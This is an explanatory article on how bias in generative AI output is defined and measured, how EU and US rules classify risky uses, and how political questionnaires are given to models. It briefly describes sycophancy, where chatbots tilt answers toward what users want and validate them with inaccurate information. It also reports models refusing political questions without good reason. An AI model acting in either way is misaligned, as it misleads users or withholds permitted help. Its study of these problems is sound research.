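# Bias in Generative AI Outputs in Politics, Science, the Environment and Other Fields

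## What counts as bias in an AI's output

Bias in generative AI is a systematic lean in the text, images or other content that an AI system produces. Most research on it concerns large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use these models to look up facts, summarise records, sift job applications and ask about elections. Researchers have looked for bias in each of these uses, but they have not always meant the same thing by "bias".

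In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested for gender bias using real social care case notes on 617 older people in England. He made a copy of each set of notes in which only the gender differed, and had four models summarise both versions. In one pair, the summary by Google's model Gemma gave Mr Smith, aged 84, a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The summary for Mrs Smith, also 84 and with the same notes, left out these details and described her this way instead: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." Access to care depends on perceived need, as LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) points out, so a summary like hers could lead to less help.

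Most readers would call this biased against women, but bias has to be judged against some standard. One possible standard is the summary for Mr Smith, since the same facts ought to yield the same description. Another is the original notes. The two standards can give different results. If Gemma had invented Mr Smith's complex history, the two summaries would still differ, but the faulty one would be his. Rickman checked for this by searching the notes and summaries for 54 medical terms. Across about 1.6 million opportunities, the four models invented only 18 terms. Gemma's summaries differed mainly because it left things out of the texts about women.

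### A departure from a reference point

In both comparisons, the outputs repeatedly depart from some standard in the same direction. Kelly's philosophical study *Bias* (2022) treats objectionable bias in general as a systematic departure from a norm or a standard of correctness. This account applies to coins as well as people, since a loaded coin departs from the standard set by a fair one. An AI model is therefore biased when its outputs depart systematically from a stated reference point.

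To measure it, a researcher gives each output a score. The score might be 1 if an answer agrees with some statement and 0 if it doesn't, or it might be the number of health problems in a summary. Then

bias = average score of the outputs − reference value

or, for $n$ outputs with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a reference value $r$,

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i - r.$$

The sign and size of a bias score show the direction and extent of the lean. This is close to how the term is used in statistics. *Relative Bias* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2025) describes statistical bias as the gap between an estimator's expected value and the true value.

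The formula does not imply that a bias is bad, but many definitions do. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, trace this habit in computing to Friedman and Nissenbaum, who in 1996 wrote of systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) refers to systematic errors that favour certain groups or worldviews, and "error" already implies that something has gone wrong. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) instead separates desired bias from unwanted bias. A model's bias against insults, for example, is one its makers want. Philosophers also disagree about the word. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against Kelly's idea that "bias" has a separate, neutral sense. Researchers can measure a bias without settling this dispute, and they have to find the gap before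 anyone can argue about whether it is unfair.

### Bias and chance

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. This variation is different from bias. Random error may distort any one result, but it "balances out on the average", according to NIST (2022), the US standards agency. Suppose an essay deserves a mark of 7. A model that gives it 6, 8, 7, 5 and 9 on five runs is erratic but unbiased, because the average is 7. A model that gives it 8 every time has a bias of one point. More runs would give a better estimate of that bias but wouldn't remove it. A screenshot of a single outrageous answer is therefore weak evidence of bias.

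A model's answers can be both inconsistent and politically slanted. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested chatbots on political quizzes and put each question three times to Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab. Arya's answers differed between runs on 42.5% of 80 questions, but still came out conservative on almost all of them.

Averages can also hide a bias. A chatbot might give left-leaning answers to users who seem left-wing and right-leaning answers to users who seem right-wing. The leans would cancel and the formula would return zero, even though almost every user would have received a slanted answer. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what it infers the user believes or wants to hear. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) stresses the flattery in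 sycophancy, where the model validates the user even when that means giving inaccurate or harmful information.

The way to catch it is to apply the formula to groups of requests separately. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a paper on a method for reducing bias, has this built into its definition. A model $f$ is biased if there is some set $S$ of inputs for which

$$D_f(y \mid x \in S) \neq D_{Y^*}(y \mid x \in S),$$

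where the left side is the distribution of the model's outputs $y$ on those inputs, the right side is the distribution of appropriate outputs, and the difference is one that other researchers could reproduce. One such set is enough. The definition also compares whole distributions, so it covers cases in which the averages match and the spread doesn't.

Taken literally, though, this definition would count nearly every model as biased, since with enough runs almost any model will differ slightly from almost any reference. To avoid this, Arbabi and Kerschbaum set a margin based on how much ordinary models vary among themselves, and treat any difference within it as practically insignificant.

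### Four reference points

The harder choice is the reference value $r$. Researchers mostly take it from one of four places.

Where a question has a known answer, researchers compare the output with the factual record, such as measurements, trial results or a patient's notes. Research on science and the environment relies on this standard most, as does some research on medicine. It is the most reliable of the four standards, but a correct answer will look biased if the record is incomplete or out of date.

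Studies of hiring, lending and care mostly use equal treatment of like cases. Rickman's version is a standard called counterfactual fairness. Write $A$ for the person's gender, $X$ for everything else about them and $\hat{Y}$ for the output. The model is fair if, for every possible output $y$,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a} = y \mid A = a, X = x) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'} = y \mid A = a, X = x).$$

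Switching the gender from $a$ to $a'$ and leaving the rest alone should not change the chance of any output. The reference value is the model's own output for the other version of the case, so the researcher needs no outside truth. But a model that omitted everyone's illnesses equally would pass. The two versions must also describe comparable situations, so Rickman dropped notes that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, where switching the gender would make the situations too different to compare.

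Political research often compares a model's answers with a population's views, usually from surveys. Researchers have to choose the population, such as American adults, the whole world or the product's users, and a match is not always desirable. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked models to invent profiles of people and compared them with real statistics. They warn that real distributions may themselves reflect social inequities. Their results also show that the same outputs can look fair against one reference point and biased against another. One model, gpt-4o-mini, made nearly everyone a liberal whatever ethnicity the person's name suggested, which is close to perfect equal treatment but far from the actual political makeup of the American public.

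The last reference point is balance between viewpoints, which belongs mainly to politics and to contested questions of value. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) breaks departures from balance into five types:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
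- refusing a political question without good reason

An answer can fail on several of these even if every fact in it is correct, so checking facts can't replace this test. Balance is also the vaguest of the four. OpenAI applies the test of even coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and deciding where they exist is itself a judgement. Even the answers OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity do not get a perfect score. Brookings notes that no definition of neutrality is widely accepted across disciplines.

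When none of the four is available, researchers can compare a model with other models instead. Arbabi and Kerschbaum measure how far one model's answers deviate from the others'. They acknowledge that this method, which works well for spotting an outlier, can't detect a lean that all the models share.

### The same answers against different references

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. A researcher asks a model 100 times whether humans are the main cause of recent global warming, and it answers yes 95 times. Among the public, 60% would answer yes. The researcher then repeats the test, adding a line to each question that identifies the user as a conservative, and again gets 95 yes answers.

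| Reference point | Reference value | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific record (yes is correct) | 100% | −5 points |
| Views of the public | 60% | +35 points |
| Equal treatment of conservative users | 95% | 0 points |
| Equal support for yes and no | 50% | +45 points |

Measured against the scientific record, the model's answers show almost no bias, and what little there is points away from the human cause. Compared with the public's answers, they lean 35 points toward it. With 100 answers, statistical uncertainty puts the model's true rate between about 89% and 98%. The shortfall from the record could therefore be as small as 2 points or as large as 11, but the gap with the public would still be at least about 30 points, which is too large for chance to explain.

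The company could close the gap with the public by retraining the model until only 60 answers in 100 were yes, but the model would then be 40 points away from the record. The bottom row is a poor standard for this question because it would require false balance, which means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. A similar standard might be reasonable for a question about the right level of income tax.

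People who disagree about the subject will tend to disagree about the row. Someone who doubts the climate science, for example, will not accept the first row as neutral. Kelly makes the general point that whom we regard as biased on a topic depends partly on what we already think about it.

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, would mostly give up the word "bias". They argue that bias is always relative to something and that researchers rarely say what, citing Ghosh and Wilson's finding that 82% of 189 papers on AI bias gave no working definition. They see no standard from which a poem or open-ended advice could depart, and would ask instead what position the model writes from. This seems right for poems, but it is less convincing for a care summary, which can be compared with the notes. For much else, researchers can answer most of the objection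 by stating their reference point.

### Where a lean can enter

A model first learns patterns from a very large body of text, a stage developers call pre-training. Whatever is over-represented in that text can show up in the model's answers. Brookings points to Reddit, whose users lean left, as a major source.

Post-training then shapes how the model answers, often using human ratings of its outputs. The raters' tastes and the company's wishes can both influence the model at this stage. In July 2025, when asked about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologised for the answer and promised a fix, and the next day's version named low birth rates. According to Brookings, this kind of retraining is the most likely reason for Grok's wider shift to the right.

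The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives its model before the user types anything. One sentence in it can change the tone or slant of every conversation. In a survey in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), users divided 100 points among the risks of system prompts. Biased worldviews received the most, with an average of 16.4 points, slightly ahead of poor standards of response, with 14.3.

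Many chatbots also search the web and base their answers on the pages they retrieve, so the choice of sources matters. But the answers don't always share the sources' slant. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's network Truth Social, cited a handful of conservative outlets in the Brookings test and still scored on the left in both quizzes.

Finally, personalisation adapts answers to an individual user, for example through memory of earlier conversations. It gives a sycophantic chatbot more information about what the user wants to hear, and two people can ask the same chatbot the same question and get answers that lean in different directions.

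It is hard to tell from an answer alone which stage caused its bias, although experiments that change one stage at a time can sometimes trace it. Test results also depend on how the researcher reaches the model. An API gives software direct access to the model, without the instructions, search and memory that a chatbot product adds. A test by API therefore mostly reflects the training text and post-training, and is easier to repeat. A test of the chatbot is closer to what people get, but the company can change any part of the product at any time.

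Many tests fall somewhere between testing the model alone and testing the full product. Brookings used the chatbots themselves but switched off memory where it could, and OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation. Rickman ran the models directly on a secure computer rather than through a product, so the result about Mrs Smith concerns Gemma itself. According to LSE, over half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but it is unclear which models they use.

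## How regulators and researchers decide which fields are at risk

Most AI laws single out the uses where errors and bias could do serious harm, and put few duties on the rest. A slanted summary of a person's needs, for example, could leave them without help at home, while a slanted film recommendation does little damage. The European Union lists uses of AI, while Colorado and California list kinds of decisions about people. The US federal government sets terms for what the answers contain in the AI it buys. A field may be missing from one of these lists because its risks are small, or only because the method used to draw up the list doesn't cover it.

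### The EU's list of uses

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and puts its heaviest duties, short of outright bans, on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into this category. A system is high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already covers, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. Many AI medical devices come in this way. A system is also high-risk if it matches a use in the EU AI Act's *Annex III*, which has eight areas:

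- biometrics, including remote face recognition and emotion recognition
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic, water and electricity
- education, including admissions, marking and the detection of cheating
- employment, from filtering job applications to promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of staff
- essential services, including public benefits and healthcare, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency calls
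- law enforcement, including lie detectors and assessments of evidence or of the risk of reoffending
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and democratic processes, including systems intended to influence elections

Each area covers only the uses listed under it, and the European Commission stresses that the list is exhaustive. For example, systems that mark exams or score people's credit are high-risk, but fraud detection systems and chatbots that explain photosynthesis to pupils aren't.

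Under Article 7 of the Act, the Commission may add a use to the list if the use falls within one of the eight areas and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already there. The Commission has to consider, among other things, how many people the system could affect, how far they depend on the outcome, whether they are in a weaker position than whoever uses the system, and how reversible the harm is. These criteria fit decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, better than they fit a misleading summary of climate research, which may misinform many people slightly without deciding anything about any of them. Adding science or the environment as a new area would require amending the Act. The Commission's first review of the list, in May 2026, found no immediate need for changes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

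The purpose a provider intends for a system determines whether it is on the list, even if a human reviews its output. Systems are exempt if they do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or if they polish work a person has already finished. The provider has to show that the exemption applies, and systems that profile people never qualify. The draft guidelines also rule out the exemption for components that materially influence how officials examine an individual case. Suppose a public authority in an EU country used a tool like the one Rickman tested to summarise care notes, to help decide who gets care. The tool's maker could call this preparation, but a summary that leaves out someone's illnesses could easily have a material influence on how officials examine that person's case.

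The Commission defends the closed list as targeted and proportionate. The extra duties don't apply to most AI systems, even within the eight areas. A system has the same status in every member state, and its provider can work out that status before selling it. High-risk systems remain legal, and the Commission argues that checks on them will make people more willing to use AI where mistakes have serious consequences. The drawbacks are that the list covers only harms its drafters foresaw, and that a system's status depends heavily on how the company describes it.

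### Elections and general chatbots

The last entry in Annex III covers systems intended to sway an election or referendum, or to affect how people vote. It excludes systems whose output voters aren't directly exposed to, such as software that schedules rallies or analyses donors. Under the Commission's draft, a party's chatbot that tries to win voters over is high-risk, and so is an AI application that questions voters and names their closest party. A chatbot that tells people where and when to vote on behalf of an election authority is not high-risk.

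ChatGPT and similar products are harder to classify. The draft excludes general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards, such as a chatbot that declines to give voting advice or offers only neutral, factual information about the election, but it does not specify how to treat a chatbot without them. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) interprets the passage to mean that such a chatbot can count as a voter advice tool. It calls the point "somewhat buried" and asks the Commission to make it an explicit rule and define which safeguards are enough.

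That reading is reasonable, but other parts of the draft count against it. A system "must be directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it", and Annex III doesn't apply if the provider's intended purpose includes no listed use. A company could therefore argue that it never meant its chatbot to advise voters. The passage on safeguards makes most sense if ignoring an obvious use can amount to intending it, but the draft doesn't clearly establish that. Under the draft, a general chatbot probably falls outside the entry if it deflects requests for voting advice, and its status is uncertain if it answers them. Voters do make such requests, which is why the Dutch data protection authority has tested chatbots' voting advice.

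The entry classifies systems by their purpose, not their bias, so a voter advice application is high-risk even if it is perfectly even-handed. A chatbot whose answers on tax or immigration lean heavily to one side is high-risk only if its maker intends it to influence a vote, whether or not it changes any votes. A company whose chatbot unintentionally picked up a lean from its training text is therefore unlikely to be covered by this entry. Other EU law may still apply. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to manage risks from their services, including AI built into them.

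### Later deadlines and sensitive data

The duties for high-risk systems have not started. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties start in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up supervision, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

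The delay will exempt some systems for longer than 16 months. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems already on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private employer could buy a screening tool in November 2027 and use it unchanged for years. Legislators did reject one proposed relaxation, so companies that judge their own Annex III system not to be high-risk must still register it in an EU database, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin.

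The other amendment relevant to bias concerns sensitive personal data. To check whether a hiring tool treats ethnic groups equally in practice, a company usually needs to know the ethnicity of some real applicants, but EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of such data. Tests that change one detail in a document, like Rickman's, don't need this data, but they can't show how a tool has treated actual applicants.

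The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias. The amended Act extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. All of them may process sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it.

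This permission supports a duty on providers of high-risk systems, who must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The amendment expressly creates no obligation to look for bias in other systems. The maker of a general chatbot may now find it easier to test for discrimination, but doesn't have to do so.

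### Decisions about people in Colorado and California

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, also regulated "high-risk" systems and tried to prevent what it called algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026 the state replaced it with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which defines its scope by the type of decision a system influences. It applies when a system processes personal data and its output materially influences a consequential decision, which means one about a person's access to, or terms for, education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, healthcare, or essential government services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people.

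Companies must tell people before using such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain within 30 days what part the technology played. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The legislators say they want consumers to receive "meaningful and understandable information". A good practical argument for this approach is that someone who has just lost a flat or a job offer can act on an explanation but has no direct use for a risk assessment in a company's files.

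However, the new law is a weaker safeguard against bias than the old one. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* notes that it drops the detailed impact assessments, and the National Law Review reports that it also drops the duties on algorithmic discrimination. The remaining rights help people contest their own cases, but a bias is a pattern across many cases. Mrs Smith could agree with every sentence of her summary and have no way of knowing that a man with the same notes would have got a different one.

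The law also exempts most general chatbots. A chatbot is exempt if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. A system that summarises information for a human reviewer is also exempt if it produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. Rickman's case is borderline because Gemma's summaries contained no score or recommendation, and the bias lay mostly in what they left out.

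The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit has complicated matters. In April 2026 xAI, the company behind Grok, challenged the 2024 law, and on 27 April a federal court suspended its enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the state's attorney general. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the court acted because a replacement was likely and did not rule on the merits. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the case was continuing in October and that enforcement was suspended.

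That description seems to conflate the two laws. According to McDermott, the attorney general's promise to hold off applied to the 2024 law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the lawsuit might still delay the new law. The attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by 1 January, and Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups complained about the tight timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws.

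California's rules came earlier, and Arnold & Porter regard them as the baseline for this kind of state regulation. The state's privacy agency lists "significant decisions" about finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare. From 2027, businesses that automate these decisions must give notice and, with exceptions, let people opt out. The threshold is higher than Colorado's because California's rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. In Colorado, a ranking can count even if a person makes the final choice.

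Federal officials have objected to state laws of this kind. In a December 2025 executive order, they argued that Colorado's original ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results to avoid differences between groups. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a July 2026 federal proposal also singled out the law, which Colorado had already repealed. The dispute is largely over whether to judge AI by equal treatment, as Colorado's 2024 law did, or by the factual record, as its federal critics do.

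### Federal purchases and ideological content

The federal government's own rules on biased content apply to what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that agencies purchase. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes both. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an ideological dogma.

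The order's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's Founding Fathers. Its supporters argue that taxpayers shouldn't pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. They can also point out that the order is modest in scope, since companies can still sell other models to everyone else.

Truth-seeking means matching the factual record, while neutrality means something closer to balance. The two principles conflict when the evidence supports a claim that one party makes and the other rejects, as it does on the causes of global warming. Researchers also dispute whether any model can be politically neutral. The neutrality rule, like the EU's election entry, depends on intention, so a political lean that a model absorbed from Reddit would not violate it, although an untruthful answer might still violate the truth-seeking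 principle.

In December 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo, M-26-04, on how agencies should apply the order. Contracting agencies have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, published a draft contract clause in March 2026 that repeated the ban on partisan judgements. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that the draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. If a company tested its model for bias against demographic groups, as some state laws were beginning to require, the government might treat the test itself as ideological.

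The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, is softer. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government keeps the right to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias in the outputs. The clause does not settle how to measure that bias, so a model could pass the contractor's tests but fail the government's.

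The Pentagon kept the original language. On 20 October it issued templates that help its buyers write the Unbiased AI Principles into their contracts, and its memo describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory. The templates list the documents vendors are to supply, and officials have to obtain enough information to judge whether a model complies. But the Pentagon lets its departments adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, so two parts of the government could set somewhat different terms for the same model.

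### One hiring tool under four sets of rules

Federal agencies have a separate policy for AI that affects people's rights or safety, and it works more like the EU's. Under an April 2025 budget office memo, a use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's access to employment, credit or housing. Agencies must presume that pre-employment screening is high-impact unless they document why a particular use isn't.

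In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, tells agencies that they can often document that their use of AI is not high-impact. Kupor considers AI that extracts and summarises an applicant's documents not to be high-impact if an official independently reviews the originals and bases the decision on them. The official's own judgement then justifies the decision. If officials in practice just approve the AI's output, the exemption does not apply and the agency must apply the full safeguards.

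OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* argues for speed, complaining that federal hiring takes 87 days on average and that agencies have been "overly cautious" in reading the high-impact standard. Critics accept that clear guidance helps but worry about the part on the high-impact standard. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that a tool can have a big influence on who gets a job and still fall outside the high-impact category. Such a tool would also avoid the required testing before use and monitoring for adverse effects.

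Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applicants, and a recruiter reviews the ranking before choosing whom to interview. In the EU the tool would be high-risk once the duties begin, because filtering applications is a listed use and the recruiter's involvement doesn't change that. The ranking would probably be enough to bring the tool under Colorado's law. California's rules might not apply if the recruiter has real authority and uses it. A federal agency could treat the tool as ordinary software if an official independently reviewed the applications and recorded the reasons for each decision.

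The American tests make sense if people actually review the AI's output, but a recruiter with 500 applications has a strong incentive to read the top 20 and trust the model about the rest. The memo addresses this risk by calling for particular care with recommendations against an applicant. That is hard to enforce because an official who agreed with the AI after careful thought and one who never opened the file can leave similar paperwork. The EU avoids this problem by disregarding human review when it classifies a system, but it therefore puts the same duties on employers who review carefully as on those who don't.

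### How researchers choose fields

Researchers can study fields that no law lists, and they may choose a field because many people use AI for it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified a large sample of conversations from consumer accounts. Nearly 80% fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Health, fitness, beauty and self-care together made up about 6%, which is still a very large number of conversations because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

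Such data measures exposure, which is only part of risk. A rare question about chemotherapy can matter more than a thousand about recipes. The categories in that study also hide some of the fields in which bias is most disputed. Politics has no category, for example, so a question about a candidate's record would be counted under a general heading for specific information. People who never use a chatbot can also be affected by one, as Mrs Smith would be if her social worker used it.

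Risk taxonomies start from the harm. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery et al., 2024) gathers more than 700 risks from 43 earlier frameworks and sorts them into seven domains. It puts discrimination and misinformation in separate domains, and the research is divided in a similar way. Studies of hiring and lending mostly focus on equal treatment, while studies of science mostly focus on accuracy. A taxonomy can help researchers spot a harm that nobody has tested for, but it can't show which harm is largest. A risk may appear in many frameworks partly because their writers read one another's work.

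NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, AI 600-1, is an official taxonomy that companies follow voluntarily. It lists 12 risks, including "harmful bias and homogenization", which covers the amplification of historical and social biases, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too similar. Including the last of these is unusual, because most definitions of bias wouldn't cover a model that gives everyone the same narrow range of answers. The profile is organised by type of harm, so it doesn't rank fields. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the profile's parent document, the AI Risk Management Framework.

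Incident databases record harms that have already happened. The best known, the AI Incident Database, draws heavily on news reports. These databases ground the choice of field in real events, but they capture some harms much better than others. A chatbot that insults a customer makes a good news story, whereas a model that describes women's health problems slightly more mildly than men's produces no single event to report, and the women concerned are unlikely to notice. A field with few recorded incidents may therefore be safe, or it may have biases that only a systematic test can find.

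Expert reviews try to weigh all of this evidence together. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned from a large international panel of experts, included a section on bias. It found that general-purpose AI can amplify social and political biases and often shows bias related to race, gender, culture, age, disability and political opinion. The 2026 edition has no such section because the report narrowed its scope to emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It kept a section on influence and manipulation but mostly left established problems such as discrimination to others. The omission is therefore poor evidence that bias has become less serious.

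These methods, like the laws, cover science and the environment poorly. In risk taxonomies, "environment" usually refers to the electricity and water that AI consumes. What models tell people about climate change or pesticides falls under misinformation, if it is included at all. Annex III covers AI used in water and energy supply, but only systems that keep the supply safe. Science is covered slightly better because the federal purchasing terms include "scientific inquiry" as a standard, but that standard applies to factual answers on any subject. Researchers who study bias in these two fields have mostly had to argue for the fields' importance themselves.

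| Field | EU Annex III | Colorado | California | US federal "high-impact" definition | US federal purchasing terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Recruitment and selection | Yes | Yes | Access to employment | Not named |
| Medicine | Access to public healthcare, health insurance, emergency triage; many devices through product law | Yes | Yes | Health and safety | Not named |
| Lending | Credit scores | Yes | Yes | Access to credit | Not named |
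| Elections | Systems intended to influence votes | No | No | Not named | Ideological content |
| Other political topics | No | No | No | Not named | Ideological content |
| Science | No | No | No | Not named | "Scientific inquiry" as a standard for factual answers |
| Environment | Only the safety of water and energy supply | No | No | Only through infrastructure and public safety | Not named; the standard for factual answers applies |

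## Political questionnaires given to models

Few laws cover a chatbot's answers on tax or immigration, but researchers have been measuring the political lean of such answers since soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Most of them have borrowed questionnaires meant for people. The procedure has five steps:

1. Show the model a fixed item, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", with a list of possible answers.
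2. Tell it to pick one answer and write nothing else.
3. Do the same for every other item, ideally several times each, because answers can vary by chance.
4. Convert each answer into a number according to how left-wing or right-wing it is.
5. Average the numbers to place the model on a political scale, or compare its answers with those of real respondents.

Researchers force models to choose an answer because many would otherwise avoid taking sides. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models one popular questionnaire without forcing them to choose. Four never picked an answer, and the most compliant model didn't pick one on about a quarter of the items. In a sample of 100 responses that didn't pick an answer, the models stressed that they could not express an opinion in 95 and gave arguments for both sides in 63. The researchers then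 tried increasingly forceful instructions, including a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job, but GPT-4 still hardly ever complied. The researchers object that if a model takes a side only under pressure, its choice is poor evidence of what it normally does.

### The Political Compass Test and the Pew typology

The questionnaire in that study was the Political Compass Test, a quiz online since 2001. It has 62 statements about the economy, society, religion, sex and other topics. Respondents choose between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website gives them two scores from −10 to +10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

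The website keeps its scoring formula secret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and working out which weights would produce the returned scores. They found that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about restricting monopolies, affects neither.

The formula can give a political score to a model whose answers don't depend on the statements. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores in the centre economically but 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end. A model that answers at random tends to score near the centre on both scales. A central score can therefore come from moderate answers, from strong answers that cancel out, or from answers unrelated to the statements.

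Debevc's team looked at individual answers to tell these apart. The smallest model they tested, a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, gave the more left-wing or libertarian answer exactly as often as chance would predict, so its position near the centre is not evidence of centrism. The largest Gemma model gave the more left-wing or libertarian answer about 70% of the time.

The Pew Political Typology is a shorter, purely American quiz from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. It sorts people into nine groups, from the "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Each question offers a choice of positions on a subject such as government or business, and researchers can score each answer as liberal or conservative.

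*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent way to compare many models, while accepting that it reduces complex beliefs to two numbers. It also cites evidence that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. These are good reasons to use the test to judge which way a model leans, but the distance from the centre is harder to interpret. The point (0, 0) is not the average view of any country's public, so a model could score −2, left of the test's centre, and still be to the right of most voters in some country.

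### Comparing a model with survey respondents

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American Trends Panel that thousands of Americans had answered. Researchers can use it to compare a model's answers with those of the American public as a whole, or of any of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

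Before a model writes its answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or symbol. The researchers read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescaled them to add up to 100%. This gave them a spread of answers for the model to compare with the spread among people, without having to ask each question hundreds of times. They treated refusals separately.

They measure the gap with the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one spread of answers into the other. Movement is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps they move, so the order of the options matters. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that always answers "not at all". A measure that ignored the order would give both models the same distance from the group.

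For options in a fixed order, the distance between spreads $P$ and $Q$ is

$$W(P,Q)=\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\right|,$$

where $N$ is the number of options and $F(k)$ is the share of answers at option $k$ or earlier. Dividing by $N-1$, the largest possible distance, gives a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a survey asks how much the government should do to reduce income inequality, with these invented results:

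| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| Democrats | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Republicans | 10% | 25% | 35% | 30% |

To match the Democrats, 30% of the model's answers must move one step from "a fair amount" to "a great deal", another 5% one step to "not much", and 5% two steps to "nothing". The total work is 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.45. Dividing by 3 gives a distance of 0.15.

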